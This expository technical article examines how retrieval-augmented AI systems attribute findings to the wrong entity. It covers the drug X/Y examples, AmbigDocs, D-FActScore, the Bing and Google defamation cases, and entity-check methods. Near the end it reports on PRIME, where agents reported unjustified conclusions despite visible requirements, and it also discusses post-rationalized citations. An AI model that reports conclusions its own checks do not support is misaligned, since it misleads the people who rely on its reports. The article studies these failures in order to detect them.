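Suppose again that the user asks whether drug X lowers the risk of stroke, and the only figure in the retrieved text is drug Y's 24%. The error can take at least three forms:

- The answer names X and the passage names only Y. The model answers, "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%."
- The answer names no drug. The model answers, "Yes. In a clinical trial, treatment lowered the risk of stroke by 24%."
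- The passage names both drugs. It reads, "In a trial that compared drug Y with drug X, drug Y lowered the risk of stroke by 24%," and the model answers, "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%."

The table shows how common checks should perform if they compare the answer with the passage and ignore the question.

| Check | Answer names X, passage names only Y | Answer names no drug | Passage names both drugs |
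|---|---|---|---|
| The cited document exists | Misses the error | Misses it | Misses it |
| The figure appears in the passage | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Every drug in the answer appears in the passage | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| No passage contradicts the answer | Usually misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| A passage entails every claim | Should catch it | Usually misses it | Should catch it, but with more difficulty |
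| Repeated answers agree | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| The model's memory agrees | Catches it only if the model remembers a different result for X | The same | The same |

A strict entailment check should flag an answer that names X when the passage names only Y, so faithfulness checks can catch some of these errors. Real checkers are less reliable than this ideal, however. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that even fine-tuned judges level off at an F1 of about 0.80 on AttributionBench, which tests whether they can tell if cited evidence supports a claim. If precision and recall were equal, such a judge would miss about one in five of its target cases. In the RefNLI test, models often accepted a sentence about something else as support.

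Averaging scores across claims can hide the error even when the checker flags it. If one sentence of a long answer attributes the trial to X and the rest describe its design, patients and results without naming a drug, only one claim fails. The answer would still fit the paper's description of "near-perfect faithfulness", even though the one unsupported claim makes the whole answer misleading.

When the answer names no drug, the passage supports the sentence about the trial. The checker's best remaining clue is the word "Yes", which in reply to this question means that drug X lowers the risk of stroke. The checker can find that the passage doesn't support this claim if the splitter writes it out in full, but not if the splitter discards "Yes" because it contains no checkable detail.

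The name can also disappear from the passage when the search system cuts a document into pieces. A trial report may name drug Y in its title and then refer only to "the treatment group". A piece from the middle of the report contains the 24% but neither drug's name. An entailment model that treats both texts as being about the same thing will label even the answer that names X as supported. Storing the document's title with every piece would remove this particular problem.

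When the passage names both drugs, it contains all nine words of "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%", so a check based on shared words gives a perfect score. Even when the passage names only Y, eight of the nine words match. To catch the error, a checker has to work out which drug the result belongs to. The error is also worse when the passage names both drugs, because a trial in which Y did better than X becomes evidence for X.

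### Why the model's memory often raises no objection

The model's memory can expose the error only if it contains a different answer to the same question. A stored fact that X is a tablet, or that it treats diabetes, doesn't conflict with a claim about strokes. For a new drug, the model may have no stored answer. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* isolated this case with invented medical facts in which every name was random, so a model couldn't guess anything from the names. Supplying the facts from a database raised accuracy by about 77 points across four models.

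Real drug names give clues because many drugs of the same class share an ending, as the beta blockers propranolol and atenolol do. A model may fill a gap in its memory with facts about a similarly named drug. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret drug names, examined 70 responses in which a model had accepted an invented drug as real. In 22, every claim traced back to some real drug. In another 33, some claims did, and in the remaining 15, none did. Most responses that accepted invented drugs expressed no uncertainty.

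The shares cover only cases in which the model had already made a mistake, so they don't show how often models borrow facts in general. The study found similar errors for real drugs, though. When a model seemed to rely mainly on part of a drug's name, its factual errors traced back to drugs with related names or uses.

A detector that compares retrieved text with the model's memory does worse when the model applies its memory of Y to X than when it has no relevant memory at all. If X and Y have similar names, the model may predict that X has the same effects as Y before it has read anything. The passage about Y then matches that prediction, and the detector finds agreement when it should have found that the model has no memory of X. The prediction may even be roughly right, since similar drugs often have similar effects, but it provides no evidence that X lowers the risk of stroke by 24%.

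### One name, several people

A check that looks for the name in the passage can tell drugs X and Y apart, but not two people who share a name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) studies how models handle shared names. One of its questions is where Judge Day was born. The documents include three judges of that name, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island.

The researchers built such questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name. For each name, they looked for two passages about different subjects that had a run of four to nine words in common, so that the topics would be similar. A language model then wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. They then searched the remaining passages for further answers, keeping an answer only if the passage entailed a statement of it with the subject's full name in place of the shared one. This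 produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.92 answers each.

The test gives the model passages that contain all the answers, so a failure can't be the search engine's fault. Lee, Ye and Choi sort the outputs into five types:

| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Gives every answer with the full name it belongs to | All three judges, each with a birthplace |
| Partial | Gives some of the answers, each with its full name | "Charles Bernard Day was born in Alabama." |
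| Ambiguous | Gives one answer without a full name | "Judge Day was born in Alabama." |
| Merged | Gives several answers without saying whose they are | "Judge Day was born in Alabama or Ohio." |
| No answer | Abstains | "The documents do not settle this." |

They consider merged answers the most problematic. An ambiguous answer may be acceptable if nearly everyone who uses the name means the same person.

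Comparing passages with one another risks producing a merged answer. A detector that doesn't check whether passages are about the same person will find a conflict over Judge Day's birthplace, and the system may then tell the user that sources disagree on whether it was Alabama or Ohio.

With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 43%, which was about 20 and 10 points better than without examples. Both models date from 2023, and current ones are probably better. The method of scoring is of more lasting interest. One of the paper's measures rewards an output $y$ for mentioning each answer $a_i$ along with the name $e_i$ of the person it belongs to:

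$$\text{EAR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(e_i, y)\, R(a_i, y)$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers, and $R$ is the share of the words in a name or answer that appear in the output. Words in the shared name, such as "Day", don't count towards $R(e_i, y)$. "Judge Day was born in Alabama" therefore scores zero, because "Day" is the only part of any judge's name it contains.

An output that swapped two judges' birthplaces would get the same score as a correct one, since all the right words would be present. Word matching passes the answer about drug X for the same reason when the passage names both drugs. Lee, Ye and Choi acknowledge this weakness and report that they found no such swap in 600 outputs. This suggests that swaps are rare in their data, but nearly all of their passages discuss only one of the people who share the name. A report that compares two drugs in the same sentence gives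 a model more opportunity to swap them.

### True claims that add up to a false biography

Conflicting birthplaces are at least detectable, but if a model combines one person's birth date with another's death date, there may be no disagreement to detect. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a model-generated biography in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Those dates would not make a reader suspicious, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a different Dick Hanley, known for American football.

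Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, they retrieved five passages and told a model to write a biography using only those passages and to cite them. The passages kept their Wikipedia titles, which sometimes include a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the model often had the information it needed to tell the people apart.

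A standard measure, FActScore, is the share of a biography's claims that a knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia, supports.

The Dick Hanley biography scores 100% because every claim has support on one page or the other, even though the biography as a whole describes a man who never existed. Citation recall, which measures whether the cited passages support the text, doesn't detect this kind of error either, because each citation can be correct on its own.

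Checking each claim more carefully doesn't help, because the claim that Dick Hanley died in December 1970 is true in a biography of the football figure and false in one of the swimmer. A checker given only the claim has to return the same verdict for both biographies, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims according to how many people a reader with no background knowledge would think the text describes. For each group $A_i$, it finds the Wikipedia page $C_i$ of the person who best fits the claims, and then checks the whole group against that page alone. If $A$ is the full set of claims, the score is

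$$\text{D-FS} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i}\sum_{a \in A_i} \mathbf{1}\left[C_i \text{ supports } a\right]$$

Suppose a biography contains ten true claims, seven about the swimmer and three about the football figure, but reads as the life of one man. The claims form one group, and the best-fitting page, the swimmer's, supports seven of them, so the score is 0.7. If the model had said that two men share the name and described each separately, the claims would form two groups and the score would be 1.0. A model therefore scores higher for telling people apart and isn't penalised for mentioning both.

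In one of the paper's real examples, a biography of John Hemming that combined facts about three men had a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%. When human annotators applied both measures to biographies by Llama-13b-chat and Tulu-v2-13b-dpo, D-FActScore was 8 to 16 points lower than FActScore. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. All these models date from 2023, so the gap between the scores is better evidence about the measures than about current models.

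D-FActScore still misses some errors because it checks each group of claims against the person who fits them best, who may not be the person the user meant. If the user meant the swimmer and the model wrote an accurate biography of the football figure, the score would be 100%. This error is closer to the original drug example, in which the answer consistently describes a single trial but attributes it to the wrong drug.

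The score is also an average, so a single claim about another man's prison sentence would barely lower the score of a long biography of a professor.

### Mistaken identity in search summaries

In a very similar case, Jeffery Battle of Laurel, Maryland, sued Microsoft in July 2023, alleging that its Bing search engine and Copilot chatbot confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name (US District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024).

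The law professor Eugene Volokh ran the search that week and described the result in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* (2023). The summary correctly described Jeffery Battle as a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor. It continued, "However, Battle was sentenced", and gave accurate facts about Jeffrey Leon Battle, a different man who had tried to join the Taliban. Volokh knew of no other website that connected the two men.

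In that second sentence, the summary shortened the name to the part the two men share. According to the complaint, which the law firm BCLP quotes, the summary linked to Jeffrey Leon Battle's Wikipedia page. A citation check would have found that the page was real and supported the sentence about the prison term as written. The summary was false because it used "However" to join facts about two men as if they described one man.

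Volokh thought this could matter legally. US law generally protects websites from liability for information that others provide, but each source here was accurate about its own subject, and Bing created the false statement by combining them. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration and paused the case without deciding whether that protection applied or whether the summary was defamatory.

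Later, in December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI summary that falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac told reporters that the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The First Nation apologised. Even if a model had stored a great deal about MacIsaac's music, it might have stored nothing that contradicted the summary, because his albums and awards don't rule out a criminal record.

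MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. Google's only explanation in a report CKOM carried that May was a general statement from December that it uses cases where its summaries misinterpret web content to improve them. The account of the shared surname therefore rests on MacIsaac's word, and no court has tested it. A notice filed on July 29 ended the case (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

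## What it proves when text and memory agree

If the retrieved text and the model's memory give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than an answer from only one of them. How much more likely depends on whether both could have given the same wrong answer, which is the only kind of error that leaves no disagreement to detect.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose the text and the model's memory each give the right answer 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in ten. Both sources are then right in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of cases. Both are wrong in 0.01 of cases, and they give the same wrong answer in a tenth of those, or 0.001. About 99.9% of matching answers ($0.81 / 0.811$) are therefore right.

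If the model learned its answer from the same page that the search returns, the two answers always match, whether the page is right or wrong. A match therefore adds nothing to the 90% confidence we would have in the page alone.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which memory copies the text's own source, $r$ the accuracy of each source, and $q$ the probability that two independent wrong answers match. Then

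$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{s\,r + (1-s)\,r^2}{s\,r + (1-s)\,r^2 + s\,(1-r) + (1-s)\,(1-r)^2\,q}$$

| How often memory copies the text's source | Matching answers that are right | Errors per 1,000 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.9% | 1 |
| On 10% of questions | 98.7% | 13 |
| On 50% of questions | 94.4% | 56 |
| Always | 90.0% | 100 |

Independent sources rarely make the same mistake, so even if memory copies the source on only one question in ten, the error rate among matching answers rises about tenfold.

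The one-in-ten assumption matters less. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but if the sources were independent, the answers they agreed on would still be correct 98.8% of the time.

Errors can also coincide without copying, because some questions are hard for every source. If each source is always right on the easiest 80% of questions and right half the time on the rest, each averages 90%, and matching answers are right 99.4% of the time overall. But on the hard questions, where a user most needs the check, matching answers are right only 91% of the time.

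### Why the sources are often not independent

Training data and search results can include the same pages. For example, many language models train on Wikipedia, and many RAG systems search it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested what three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters remembered of Wikipedia. Without the relevant passage, the models could name roughly half of the people, places and other entities in the test. When a search returns a Wikipedia page about one of those entities, the model's memory may well come from the same text. If so, agreement between the two adds no evidence, just as several planted passages add none by matching each other.

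An operator can estimate how much a model already knows about a document collection. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) describes a score for this. The model responds to 50 prompts about concepts in the collection without seeing any documents, and the score is the average similarity between its responses and the source passages. A high score suggests that the model's memory will often agree with the retrieved text, but it can't show whether the model learned the material from those same pages or from an independent source.

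Two wrong answers may also match because one mistake is especially easy to make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got the same multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options, where wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models matched on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer matched more often, and so did more accurate models.

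These figures compare models with other models, not with documents. But if a language model wrote the retrieved page, agreement between the page and another model's memory is partly agreement between two models. Copying is still the larger worry, because even with $q$ at 0.87, independent sources that agreed would be right 98.9% of the time in the example above.

### Citation after the fact

Agreement also makes it hard to tell whether an answer came from the text or from memory, as when a model reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and then says so. This is common in some benchmarks. In *When Context Misleads*, all five models answered more than 60% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any text, so a right answer with a passage is weak evidence that the model used the passage. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the figure was mostly 25% to 32%.

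A supporting citation doesn't prove that the model took its answer from the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that supports this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from memory and then attached a document that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way. If the model matches only the word "Berlin", it may cite a page about the city's nightlife.

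A citation is faithful in their sense only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and helped cause it. Ordinary citation checks don't test the causal condition.

The researchers looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions from Natural Questions and cited its documents. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and ran the question again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words.

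The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. It then cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but this doesn't mean that the same share of answers came from memory. The model could have read the answer in the original document and then cited every plausible document that contained the same words. The much lower rate for random documents suggests that the model didn't rely on matching words alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of careless citation than of answering from memory, and it covers only one model.

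### Right answers without the evidence

Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, checked whether the search had found the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care, with three retrieved passages for each. It was right on 71% of the questions, but the passages contained the answer to only 57.6%. The paper calls this 14-point gap between apparent and evidence-based success the "Accuracy Fallacy".

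The model answered 42 questions correctly, and the search found the answer to 34. At least eight correct answers must therefore have come without the evidence, and more if the model got any of the 34 wrong. These plausibly came from memory, since the same model was right on 35% of the questions without documents, and that rate would give about nine correct answers on the 25 questions with no evidence.

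The paper also classifies 33.9% of the responses as "lucky guesses", meaning that the search missed the answer but a judge model still rated the response as adhering to the passages. Despite the label, not all of these responses can have been correct, because together with the 49.2% in which the model used the evidence effectively, they would exceed the 71% accuracy.

More worryingly, the judge gave passing adherence scores to 20 of the 25 responses whose passages lacked the answer. Some of those passages may have contained the answer in a form that the automatic check missed, and 59 questions is a small sample. Still, a high adherence score here didn't guarantee that the evidence was present.

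A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the output changes. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, gave models identical prompts about 119 lung cancer cases and substituted only the evidence. Their index is the share of a model's unsupported claims that the real evidence removes. If $U$ is the rate of unsupported claims without that evidence and $G$ the rate with it, the index amounts to

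$$\text{HDI} = \frac{U - G}{U}$$

Suppose the evidence lowers one model's rate of unsupported claims from 60% to 6% and another's from 10% to 6%. Both models then have 94% of their claims supported, but the index is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Across the four models in the study, support with the evidence ranged only from 81.9% to 93.2%, while the index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984.

A low index may mean either that the model is repeating what it would have written anyway, or that it sensibly declines to answer when it has no evidence, which leaves little for the evidence to correct. Gonehal and colleagues separate the two by measuring how similar the outputs are with and without the evidence. For GPT-5.4-mini, the overlap was only 3.2%, so they attribute its low index to refusals.

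### Detecting the source without a conflict

A probe on the model's hidden states avoids the extra run, but many earlier probes were trained on conflicts, where the answer shows whether the model used the text or its memory. Brink and colleagues found a way to train probes without conflicts.

The researchers took a named entity from a Wikipedia passage and tested whether the model could produce the name without the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so the model had to use its memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in place, so the model had to read it. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence that called for the name. Because only one source was available each time, the researchers could label every example as memory or passage without human annotation.

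On articles held out from training, the probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96 at the last token of the name and about 0.92 at the first token of the answer. A classifier given only the wording of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the result but not most of it.

A probe could score well just by detecting whether the input contains a relevant passage. To test this, the researchers paired irrelevant passages with questions the models could answer from memory, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. But when an irrelevant passage contained the words of the answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724.

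When the model knew the answer and a relevant passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the text. Models may usually read the answer even when they could equally well remember it, but a probe biased towards "text" whenever the answer appears in the passage would give a similar figure. This is the one case with no reliable label to check against, because both sources were available. The drop to 0.724 suggests that this probe is at least slightly biased in that way.

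Knowing whether a model answered from the passage or from memory can help predict errors. Using an irrelevant passage when the question required memory raised the error rate by up to about 70%, and using memory when the question required the passage raised it by about 30%. Yet many answers from the appropriate source were still wrong. If the passage and memory contain the same mistake, it makes no difference which one the model used.

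### Judges that already know the answer

A judge model can mistake a statement for a supported one because it agrees with the model's own memory, as some of GPT-4o's mistakes on FHSumBench suggested. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had four large models list every statement in a summary that the source text did not support. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67.

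The researchers then examined 150 errors that each model had missed. For all four models, the most common kind was a true statement that did not appear in the text. For example, a summary of a text about a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid might include the asteroid's name, Ryugu, when the text doesn't. Of GPT-4o's 150 misses, 102 were true additions and 17 were false additions. These counts don't prove that true additions are harder to catch, since the summaries may have contained more of them.

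A counterfactual test gave stronger evidence. Annotators replaced the true additions with similar but false ones, such as another British city in place of London. The source text mentioned neither city, so both versions were equally unsupported, but GPT-4o now caught 88.1% of the errors. It would probably have caught some on a second attempt anyway, because the researchers had chosen only errors it had missed once, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. GPT-4o also rated most of the original additions as almost certainly true, which fits the explanation that its own knowledge misled it.

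The judge's task was to compare the summary with the text, but its verdicts depended heavily on its memory. In effect, it caught unsupported statements when they contradicted that memory. If the generator and the judge have both learned the same false figure for drug X, the generator could add that figure to its answer, and the judge might accept it even though no passage contains it. A strict reader with no knowledge of drug X would be more likely to reject it.

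### What a high score under agreement measures

Detectors can look especially good when text and memory agree. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) attached a small classifier to the middle layer of a language model and trained the two together so that the classifier would flag tokens unsupported by the retrieved text. They tested this and other detectors on ConflictQA, a set of questions with passages that agree or conflict with a model's memory. The other detectors included MiniCheck, which compares the answer with the text, and HallucinationProbes, which uses a language model's hidden states. The figures are AUROC for whole answers.

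| Detector | Text and memory agree | Text and memory conflict | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.693 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.723 |

All three detectors scored highest when text and memory agreed, and much lower without text. Under agreement, an answer that differs from one source also differs from the other, which makes it easy to spot. But an answer that repeats an error shared by both sources differs from neither, so the high scores don't show that the detectors are safest to trust under agreement.

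The way the test counts errors may hide this. MiniCheck checks only whether the text supports an answer, yet it scored 0.954 when the text contradicted memory. This suggests that the labels, too, depended mostly on whether the text supported the answer. If so, an answer that repeated a false passage would have counted as correct.

ConflictQA contains false passages that agree with a model's memory. To build it, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had a model answer each question from memory and write a passage supporting its answer. They added a second passage arguing for a different answer. They deliberately kept questions the model had answered wrongly, and there were many because GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of the questions from PopQA, one of their two sources. In one example, ChatGPT answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The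 Cardinal*. The producer was Otto Preminger, so the passage that agrees with memory is false and the one that conflicts with it is true.

Ridder and colleagues used the PopQA questions and assumed that the models had learned the facts in the most popular Wikipedia articles. Wrong memories are presumably rarer for popular subjects, so errors shared by text and memory may have been a small part of their test.

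A small share of shared errors barely affects the AUROC, even if the labels do follow the truth. Suppose a detector ranks every answer that departs from the text above every right answer, but can't tell shared errors from right answers at all. If $f$ is the share of errors that are shared, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

If 8% of errors were shared, this detector would score 0.96, about the same as RAGognizer, even though it cannot recognise a shared error. If half were shared, it would score 0.75. To measure whether a detector can recognise shared errors, a test would need to compare answers that repeat a false passage with answers that repeat a true one, using only questions on which the model's memory matches the passage.

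Another approach is to train a detector on whether each source leads to a true answer. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted questions into four cases by whether a model answered correctly from memory and with the text: both right, only memory right, only the text right, and neither right. They argue that methods that only choose between the sources leave out the last case. On ConflictQA, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 22.7% of questions from memory and 46.8% with the text, so at least 30.5% of questions fell into that case.

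SABER separately estimates the reliability of the model's answer from memory and its answer from the text, and can abstain if both estimates are low. The model reasons several times from each source and then evaluates that reasoning, and two small classifiers make the estimates from its hidden states. Without abstaining, SABER raised accuracy on ConflictQA from 46.8% to 53.5%.

SABER can therefore reject an answer on which text and memory agree, which a pure contradiction detector cannot. It is less clear whether SABER would recognise an error that text and memory share. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood and then reads it in the text may have much the same hidden states as one that has learned and read the truth. Also, in some of the cases where neither answer is right, the two wrong answers differ, and an ordinary comparison would already flag those.

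## Checking which entity the evidence is about

A detector can also check directly whether the evidence is about the entity in the question. This check does not depend on disagreement, so it can catch a wrong-entity answer even when the model has no memory of drug X and every sampled answer gives the same figure.

### The steps of an entity check

1. Identify the entity in the question, with enough detail to tell it from others of the same name.
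2. Restore that entity to every claim in the answer that leaves it out. Pronouns, general words such as "treatment" and bare replies such as "Yes" all become full claims. If the answer names another entity, keep that name.
3. Identify the subject of each finding in the cited passages, using the document's title if the passage has no name.
4. Decide whether the entity in the claim and the subject of the finding are the same, different or impossible to match.
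5. If they are the same, test whether the finding supports the claim.

Let $e(k)$ be the entity in claim $k$ and $s(f)$ the subject of finding $f$. The check accepts a claim if at least one finding meets both conditions:

$$\text{accept}(k) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists f : s(f) = e(k) \,\land\, f \models k\right]$$

Suppose the question is whether drug X lowers the risk of stroke, and the only passage reports that drug Y lowered it by 24%. One model outputs, "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%." Another outputs, "Yes. In a clinical trial, treatment lowered the risk of stroke by 24%." Restoring the drug's name in the second answer makes it the same claim as the first. The finding is about Y, so the check rejects the claim without testing whether the passage supports it. If the passage names both drugs, step 3 has to assign the 24% to Y.

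The identity test needs to come before the support test because natural language inference models tend to treat two texts as if they were about the same thing. With this order, every pair that reaches the support test is about the same entity, so a trial of Y can't count as contradicting a correct claim about X.

An answer that says only "Drug Y lowered the risk of stroke by 24%" would pass, because the claim and the finding are both about Y, but it doesn't answer the question about X. The system therefore also needs to check that the answer either makes a supported claim about X or says that the search found none.

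### The reported accuracy

Caruzzo and colleagues report detecting wrong-entity answers with 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall by checking whether the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question.

They measured this against human labels, using inverse-probability weighting to correct for labelling some kinds of answer more often than others. For example, if people label every flagged answer but only a tenth of the rest, each label from the rest counts ten times. Recall is then the less certain figure, because missed errors are all among the unflagged answers, and finding one more in the labelled sample would add ten to their estimated number.

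Precision also depends on how common the error is. In the deployed system, 7.8% of responses were wrong-entity answers. If the 97.0% precision applies there, the check wrongly flagged about 0.26% of the other responses. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same but 1% of responses had this error, precision would be about 79%.

### Matching the answer's names to the evidence

Caruzzo and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no existing framework included such a check. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference that month, describes a method that sounds as if it includes one. For each mention $s$ in an answer (a name, number or noun phrase), the method selects the most relevant stretch of retrieved text, $e^*$, and computes three scores.

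The identity score is 1 if either text contains the other, and otherwise depends on how many words they share:

$$\text{Id}(s, e^*) = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[s \subseteq e^* \lor e^* \subseteq s],\ \text{TSR}(s, e^*)\right)$$

Here TSR is a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. The meaning score, $\text{Sem}(s, e^*)$, is the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors. The consistency score compares the numbers in them, $N(s)$ and $N(e^*)$:

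$$\text{Con}(s, e^*) = \frac{|N(s) \cap N(e^*)|}{|N(s) \cup N(e^*)|}$$

If the mention is "24%" and the evidence contains both 24% and 8,000 patients, the consistency score is only 0.5, although nothing is wrong.

A weighted sum gives the support for the mention. The weights $w$ differ between names, numbers and noun phrases:

$$S(s) = w_I\,\text{Id} + w_S\,\text{Sem} + w_C\left(\text{Con} + b\,A(Q, e^*)\right)$$

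The term $A(Q, e^*)$ is 1 if the evidence contains key terms from the question $Q$, and 0 otherwise. The method then subtracts a penalty if simple pattern matching finds a contradiction, such as a mismatched date. The result is the support margin, $M$.

The perturbation test is meant to expose accidental matches. The method recomputes the support after removing the strongest piece of evidence, after normalising punctuation and capitals, after collapsing spaces, and after deleting everything except letters and digits. Let $R$ be the lowest of these scores. If an entity appears several times, the method averages its best support scores but keeps its worst contradiction and its lowest $R$. The entity's risk is then

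$$\text{risk} = \sigma(-M)\left(1 - \sigma(R)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

and the answer's risk is the highest risk of any entity in it.

This could catch the answer "Drug X lowered the risk of stroke by 24%" when the passage names only drug Y. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name "Drug X" has little support ($M = 0.2$, $R = 0.1$) and "24%" has a lot ($M = 0.9$, $R = 0.8$). Their risks are 0.21 and 0.09, and the answer's risk is the higher of the two, 0.21. Averaging them would have partly hidden the wrong name. Partial matches could still be a problem for similar names, since "insulin glargine" would get some credit from a passage about insulin lispro.

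If the answer says only that "treatment" lowered the risk by 24%, every mention matches the passage and the risk score falls to about 0.09. If the passage names both drugs, X's name matches too. In both cases the wrong-entity answer looks as sound as a correct one. The question affects the score only through the bonus for its key terms, and the word "stroke" might be enough to trigger that bonus.

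The perturbations don't help, because none of them changes the entity. Removing the strongest evidence would lower the score if Y's trial were the only source of the 24%, but it would also lower the score of a correct answer based on a single trial of X. A more useful perturbation would replace X in the question with another drug. If the support hardly changed, the method would not have tested which drug the evidence was about.

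With Llama 2 13B, the method reached an AUROC of 87.89% on RAGTruth, compared with 84.55% for the best competing detector, and averaged 87.55% over three datasets. These results come from a model that Jia and colleagues fine-tuned on labels derived from the scores, so the model may not follow the formulas exactly. The results measure how well the method finds unsupported content in general, so they don't show how many wrong-entity answers it would catch.

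### Telling a judge to compare the subjects

A simpler approach is to put the identity test in a judge model's instructions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of 300 claims from professional fact-checks. The prompt says that if the passage and the claim are about different things with the same name, such as a planet and a chemical element, the passage is irrelevant and can neither support nor refute the claim. All the judges received this rule, so the study doesn't show whether it made any difference.

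Some results suggest that instructions are not enough. In one condition, the researchers withheld each claim's own evidence and supplied only passages written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers' labels. Some passages may have been relevant by chance, or the judges may have used their memory.

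One case from the same condition was clearly a mismatch. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the unrelated passages attributed a different statement to a prank website called React 365. In a procedure that gave the 9-billion-parameter model several roles in turn, the model quoted this passage as evidence against the claim in two roles. As the auditor, it accepted the quotation, although it was instructed to accept only evidence about the same entity. A larger model, used as the auditor, rejected the quotation.

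Larger judges also made the opposite mistake. Another claim named two men who had each received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the incident and the sentences but called the men only "the pair". The 9-billion-parameter judge accepted the evidence and noted that the names were missing. The 27-billion-parameter judge declined to decide because the names were missing, but the fact-checkers had labelled the claim "supported". A strict rule that evidence must include the names would reject many passages like this one, in which the details of the event make the identity fairly clear.

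A model can also run a check and then ignore the result. In *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), agents checked public records against fixed requirements. An agent that could see the requirements and its own results still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of 480 tasks. The rate was zero when a separate program blocked any conclusion without the required checks, but the design guaranteed this because the program applied the same rules as the scoring. The results still suggest that a RAG system should block a claim until it has recorded a match between the entities, rather than just ask the model to look for one.

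Such a gate depends on the accuracy of the judgments it records. In a version of the test where models judged written evidence, 10.1% of the accepted judgments were wrong. Requiring a second judgment that agreed with the first reduced the error rate to 2.7% and required about 1.2 extra model calls per task. These judgments were not specifically about identity, and a second judgment helps less if both models confuse the same two drugs.

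### One drug under several names

An entity check raises a false alarm if it treats two names for one thing as two things. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, met this problem in a study of how often texts mention what a drug treats and which conditions make it dangerous. To find official US labels for 574 drugs, they searched by generic name, then by substance and then by brand. One label they quote calls the same antidepressant both Marplan and isocarboxazid. If a retriever returned a passage from that label that used only "Marplan", a checker without a list of brand names would wrongly reject it as evidence about isocarboxazid.

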